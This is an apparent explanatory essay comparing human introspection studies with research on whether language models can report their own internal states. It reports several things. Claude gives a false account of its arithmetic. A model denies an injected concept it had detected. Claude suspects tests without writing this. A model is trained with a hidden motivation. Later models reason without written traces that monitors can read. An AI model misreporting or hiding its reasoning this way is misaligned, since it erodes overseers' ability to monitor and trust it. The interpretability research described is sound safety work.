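Evidence from open models suggests that latent planning generally increases with scale, so the strongest models may plan further ahead. Reasoning training could add to this. A reasoning model learns partly from the results of its own long attempts, and an early mistake can prevent it from earning the reward. In ordinary training, a mistake doesn't carry forward because the model predicts each word from the original text. Hanna and Ameisen expect reasoning training to put more pressure on models to plan, but their experiments did not test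 this.

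## What people and models say about their own thinking

Asking a model what it is thinking takes seconds, but working out what happened in its activations can take hours. Psychologists who study inner speech have to rely largely on asking people, and they still disagree about how far to trust the answers. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some philosophers and psychologists closely link introspection, the awareness of one's own thought processes, to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

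### Sampling thoughts with a beeper

In the 1970s the psychologist Russell Hurlburt began sampling people's thoughts at random moments. A participant carries a beeper that goes off a few times a day, and notes whatever was in their mind just before each beep. Within a day, Hurlburt or a colleague interviews them about each moment. The interviewer asks only what, if anything, the participant was experiencing, not whether they were talking to themselves. The sampling continues for several days, because at first most people describe what they usually do instead of what was happening at the beep.

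In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt reported results from 30 students, who each described their experience at ten moments when a beeper sounded. On average, the students were talking silently to themselves at 26% of the beeps and picturing something at 34%. At 22% they had a definite thought without words or images, such as wondering whether a friend would be late. Some students reported no inner speech, while others reported it at up to three-quarters of the beeps.

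Ten moments per person is a small sample, but chance can't explain the whole range. If every student used inner speech a quarter of the time, about 6% would report none in ten beeps, but only about one in 300 would report it seven times or more.

Questionnaires may overstate how often people talk to themselves. In 2015 Ben Alderson-Day and Charles Fernyhough had 51 students fill in a questionnaire about their inner speech and also answer questions on their phones at random times over two weeks. The students reported less of every kind of inner speech when asked about a particular moment. On two of the four scales, the two sets of answers did not reliably correlate. Someone who tries to recall how often they talk to themselves will probably think of times when they did and overlook the many moments when they did not.

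Nedergaard and Lupyan chose their participants by questionnaire, so their two groups may have differed less in inner speech than the scores suggest. But the scores predicted how well participants remembered words and recognised rhymes, so they must have measured something relevant.

### Can people describe a single moment?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people know their own experience well, even while they are having it. He and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt interviewed a young woman they call Melanie about what she was experiencing just before a beeper sounded at random times. They published the interviews, together with their disagreements, in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007).

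Schwitzgebel gives the example of a 1942 survey in which about 71% of American students said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When he repeated the questions some 60 years later, only about 18% said so. He thinks people in the age of black-and-white films probably described their dreams by comparing them to films, though the dreams themselves may have changed. People might likewise describe their thoughts as an inner voice because novels and films present thoughts that way. Melanie also had to remember each moment until the interview, and an interviewer's questions can shape what someone seems to remember.

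Hurlburt agrees that people's general statements about their inner lives are unreliable, and the dream survey asked for general statements. He argues that people can describe a single recent moment much more accurately, after practice and with an interviewer who avoids leading questions. Some participants who expect to find constant inner speech report hardly any, so they are not just repeating what they already believed. Schwitzgebel can answer that they may have picked up Hurlburt's beliefs instead. More interviews won't settle this, because the same objection applies to every interview.

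A 2016 brain-scanning study by Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues partly addresses this problem. Five people who had trained with the beeper lay in a scanner while it went off at random. The researchers compared moments of spontaneous inner speech with a task in which the same people silently repeated words on request. A brain area that processes sound became more active during spontaneous inner speech but less active during the task. This difference would be surprising if the reports had no connection to brain activity. The result is tentative because the study included only five people, and it can't confirm which words they said to themselves.

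### Reasons people give for their choices

People are less reliable when explaining why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described 52 shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen based on quality. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked directly.

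In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess what would influence people in such experiments, and the guesses resembled the participants' own explanations. This suggests that the participants were relying on the same common-sense theories as everyone else rather than observing the causes of their behaviour.

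Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the stockings' position may have influenced shoppers' choices only indirectly. If shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer whichever pair they had seen last, they could truthfully say that this pair had seemed better, although their answer would be incomplete.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are thinking about and what they plan to do. The woman who is moving can therefore be right that she has chosen the second flat and about the words that went through her head, but wrong that the garden didn't influence her choice. Reports of inner speech are among the more reliable ones, as long as they don't also claim that the inner speech caused the decision.

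### Why a model's word counts for less

A model's training text includes novels, diaries and forum posts about the voice in people's heads, so "yes" is a likely answer when a user asks whether it has an inner monologue, whether or not anything similar happens in the network. A denial is also weak evidence, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves. People also learn from others how to describe their thinking, but a child told to say words in her head can try it and notice what happens. Nobody has shown that models learn such descriptions in a comparable way.

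In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets out four requirements for a genuine introspective report. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so a model that calls itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to does not qualify. The state must affect the report internally, not through text the model has already written and can reread. The model must also represent that it is in that state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" while it answers a question about its thoughts, it may write "I am thinking about love" without recognising anything about itself.

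A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the process it used. In a March 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was somewhere in the low nineties. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

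Claude had described the method that schools teach, which is a sound way to add 36 and 59, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. Researchers found the mistake in Claude's description because they had an independent account of the computation. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar mistake when they gave a plausible reason that anyone could have supplied. Most people also can't describe how they remember that seven eights are 56, so machines aren't alone in explaining their own calculations poorly.

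### Injecting a concept

Researchers usually can't compare a model's report with its thoughts, because they don't know what those thoughts are. Lindsey solved this by inserting a known thought. He recorded Claude's activations when a prompt asked it to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a representation of that word. He added this representation to Claude's activations in a different conversation, where the prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether Claude noticed one.

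In one trial Lindsey used the difference between a text in capital letters and an ordinary one, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. To succeed, the model had to name the concept correctly, and it had to say that it noticed something before naming it, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text. Another Claude model graded the answers.

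| What Lindsey did | Result for Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Injected a word's activations, at the best layer and strength | About 20% of trials successful |
| Injected nothing | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Changed the prompt so that Claude could mention the word without claiming to detect it | 18% of 50 trials successful |
| Injected random numbers, at a higher strength | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
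| Asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection |

The 20% is a best case because Lindsey chose the layer and injection strength that worked best. The absence of false alarms is more impressive, although a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce none in 100 trials about 5% of the time. Lindsey also found that injections did not make Claude say yes more often to unrelated questions it normally answered no to.

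Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on planning. He showed Claude a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey injected "bread" into Claude's activations before the reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional. Injecting it after the reply did not have that effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on an earlier internal state, as a report of an intention should.

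Claude also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. A self-report can draw on a real internal state and still contain a made-up explanation. Lindsey gives the same warning about the injected thoughts. Claude sometimes called them "overly intense" or described an emotional reaction, but the experiment tested only whether it detected and named the concept.

Claude could also hold a concept in its activations while writing about something else. While copying an unrelated sentence, it represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. Even when told not to, it represented them slightly more strongly than usual. This is perhaps the closest these experiments come to silent thought, but a monologue needs a series of thoughts, and Claude was representing a single word.

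### Does the model notice a thought or just something odd?

Other researchers reproduced the basic result in models that anyone can examine. They disagree about what the models detect.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models often detected that a concept had been injected but could not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed less text to detect an injection than to guess the right concept. This is a kind of awareness, but it would be a poor basis for reporting an inner monologue, which consists of particular words.

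Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models could tell an injection from the influence of a prompt. In some trials they injected nothing and instead began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result with few false alarms, but both often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated through the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

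This is good evidence that these models did not recognise injections as such. But telling a model to be obsessed with something also changes its activations, so a model that then reports an intrusive thought isn't completely wrong about its internal state. Singh and colleagues would reply that noticing an odd state doesn't require representing it as one's own. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers exceeded a threshold, and nobody would credit it with introspection.

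Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the more common label. Like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, an observer with no access to the models' internal states could give the same answers, so the answers were not evidence that the models had such access.

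Training and prompting also strongly affect what models report. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected injections best when answering as the assistant character their developers had trained. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that when Macar's group suppressed the activations behind refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In the paper's own experiments, a Qwen model denied any injection in its answers even though its activations contained signs that it had detected one. A document about how AI introspection might work raised this model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, but a similar document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

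A model's denial may reflect how it was trained to talk about itself, and rewording the question can change the answer from yes to no. Shiller (2026) ran the main experiments on a wide range of models in *LLM Introspection*, called the results "fairly messy", and concluded that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. The most promising candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can test in this way, and Shiller thinks it is up to those developers to show that their models are different.

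### Translating activations into text

A developer can also train a second model to describe the first model's activations, rather than rely on the first model's own account. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system made from three copies of a language model. The first produces the activations that researchers want to understand. The second turns an activation into a short text, and the third tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

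Suppose the first copy is writing a couplet and has already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme. If the translation mentions only that the text is a poem about a carrot, the third copy lacks the information to restore the part of the activation that represents "rabbit". A translation that mentions the planned word should allow a better reconstruction. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed this couplet, the translation described a plan to end with "rabbit".

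A description can produce a good reconstruction and still be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or even readable text. An invented detail may do little harm to the reconstruction if the rest of the description is right. One description wrongly included "Wearing my white jacket" as a phrase from the text. Researchers can easily catch such a mistake by checking the original text, but mistakes about what the model was thinking are harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

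Anthropic used the translations to estimate how often Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. On a benchmark of software problems, the translations indicated such a suspicion in 26% of cases. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, and in ordinary conversations it was below 1%. The contrast suggests the translator doesn't invent suspicions at random. But the translator is also a language model, and it might infer that suspicion would be appropriate from signs that the task is artificial. Here too, researchers need to show that the translations depend on more than the input.

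A stricter check is a game with a known answer. Anthropic trained a Claude model to have a hidden motivation that made it behave oddly in many situations, for example by adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI investigator with access to the translations identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, and in less than 3% with only other tools. The translations evidently contained useful information, but the investigator still failed in most attempts.

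Even an accurate translation doesn't show that a model has an inner monologue, because the translator produces sentences whatever form the original information took. In one test, it translated Claude's activations as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which sounds like inner speech, but the wording was the translator's. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with a method that reads out separate concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such method, the Jacobian lens, which they found better at revealing the intermediate steps a model uses in its reasoning. Its output is more like the "Texas" step in the question about Dallas than like inner speech.

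The need for such tools has grown as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same December update, Anthropic's team says that it already runs monitors based on tools for translating activations, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

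### What a report is worth

The value of a report as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs when it is true than when it is false. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected concept about 20% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was probably no higher than 3%. A correct report should therefore raise the odds that a concept was injected at least sixfold. The absence of a report is weak evidence even in this experiment, the most favourable one. It lowers the odds by only about a fifth, because Claude missed most injections.

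Researchers don't know what in a network would count as an inner monologue, so they can't measure how often models falsely report having one or calculate how much weight such a report deserves. The training text makes models likely to report an inner monologue whether or not they have one, so the report should hardly change anyone's mind. An unchecked report from a person deserves more weight, because the listener knows from their own experience that human brains can produce inner speech.

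Researchers can still use a report they don't believe by treating it as a hypothesis. If an agent says that it postponed a task because it expected a later step to fail, they can look for a representation of the expected failure and test whether suppressing it changes the order of the work.
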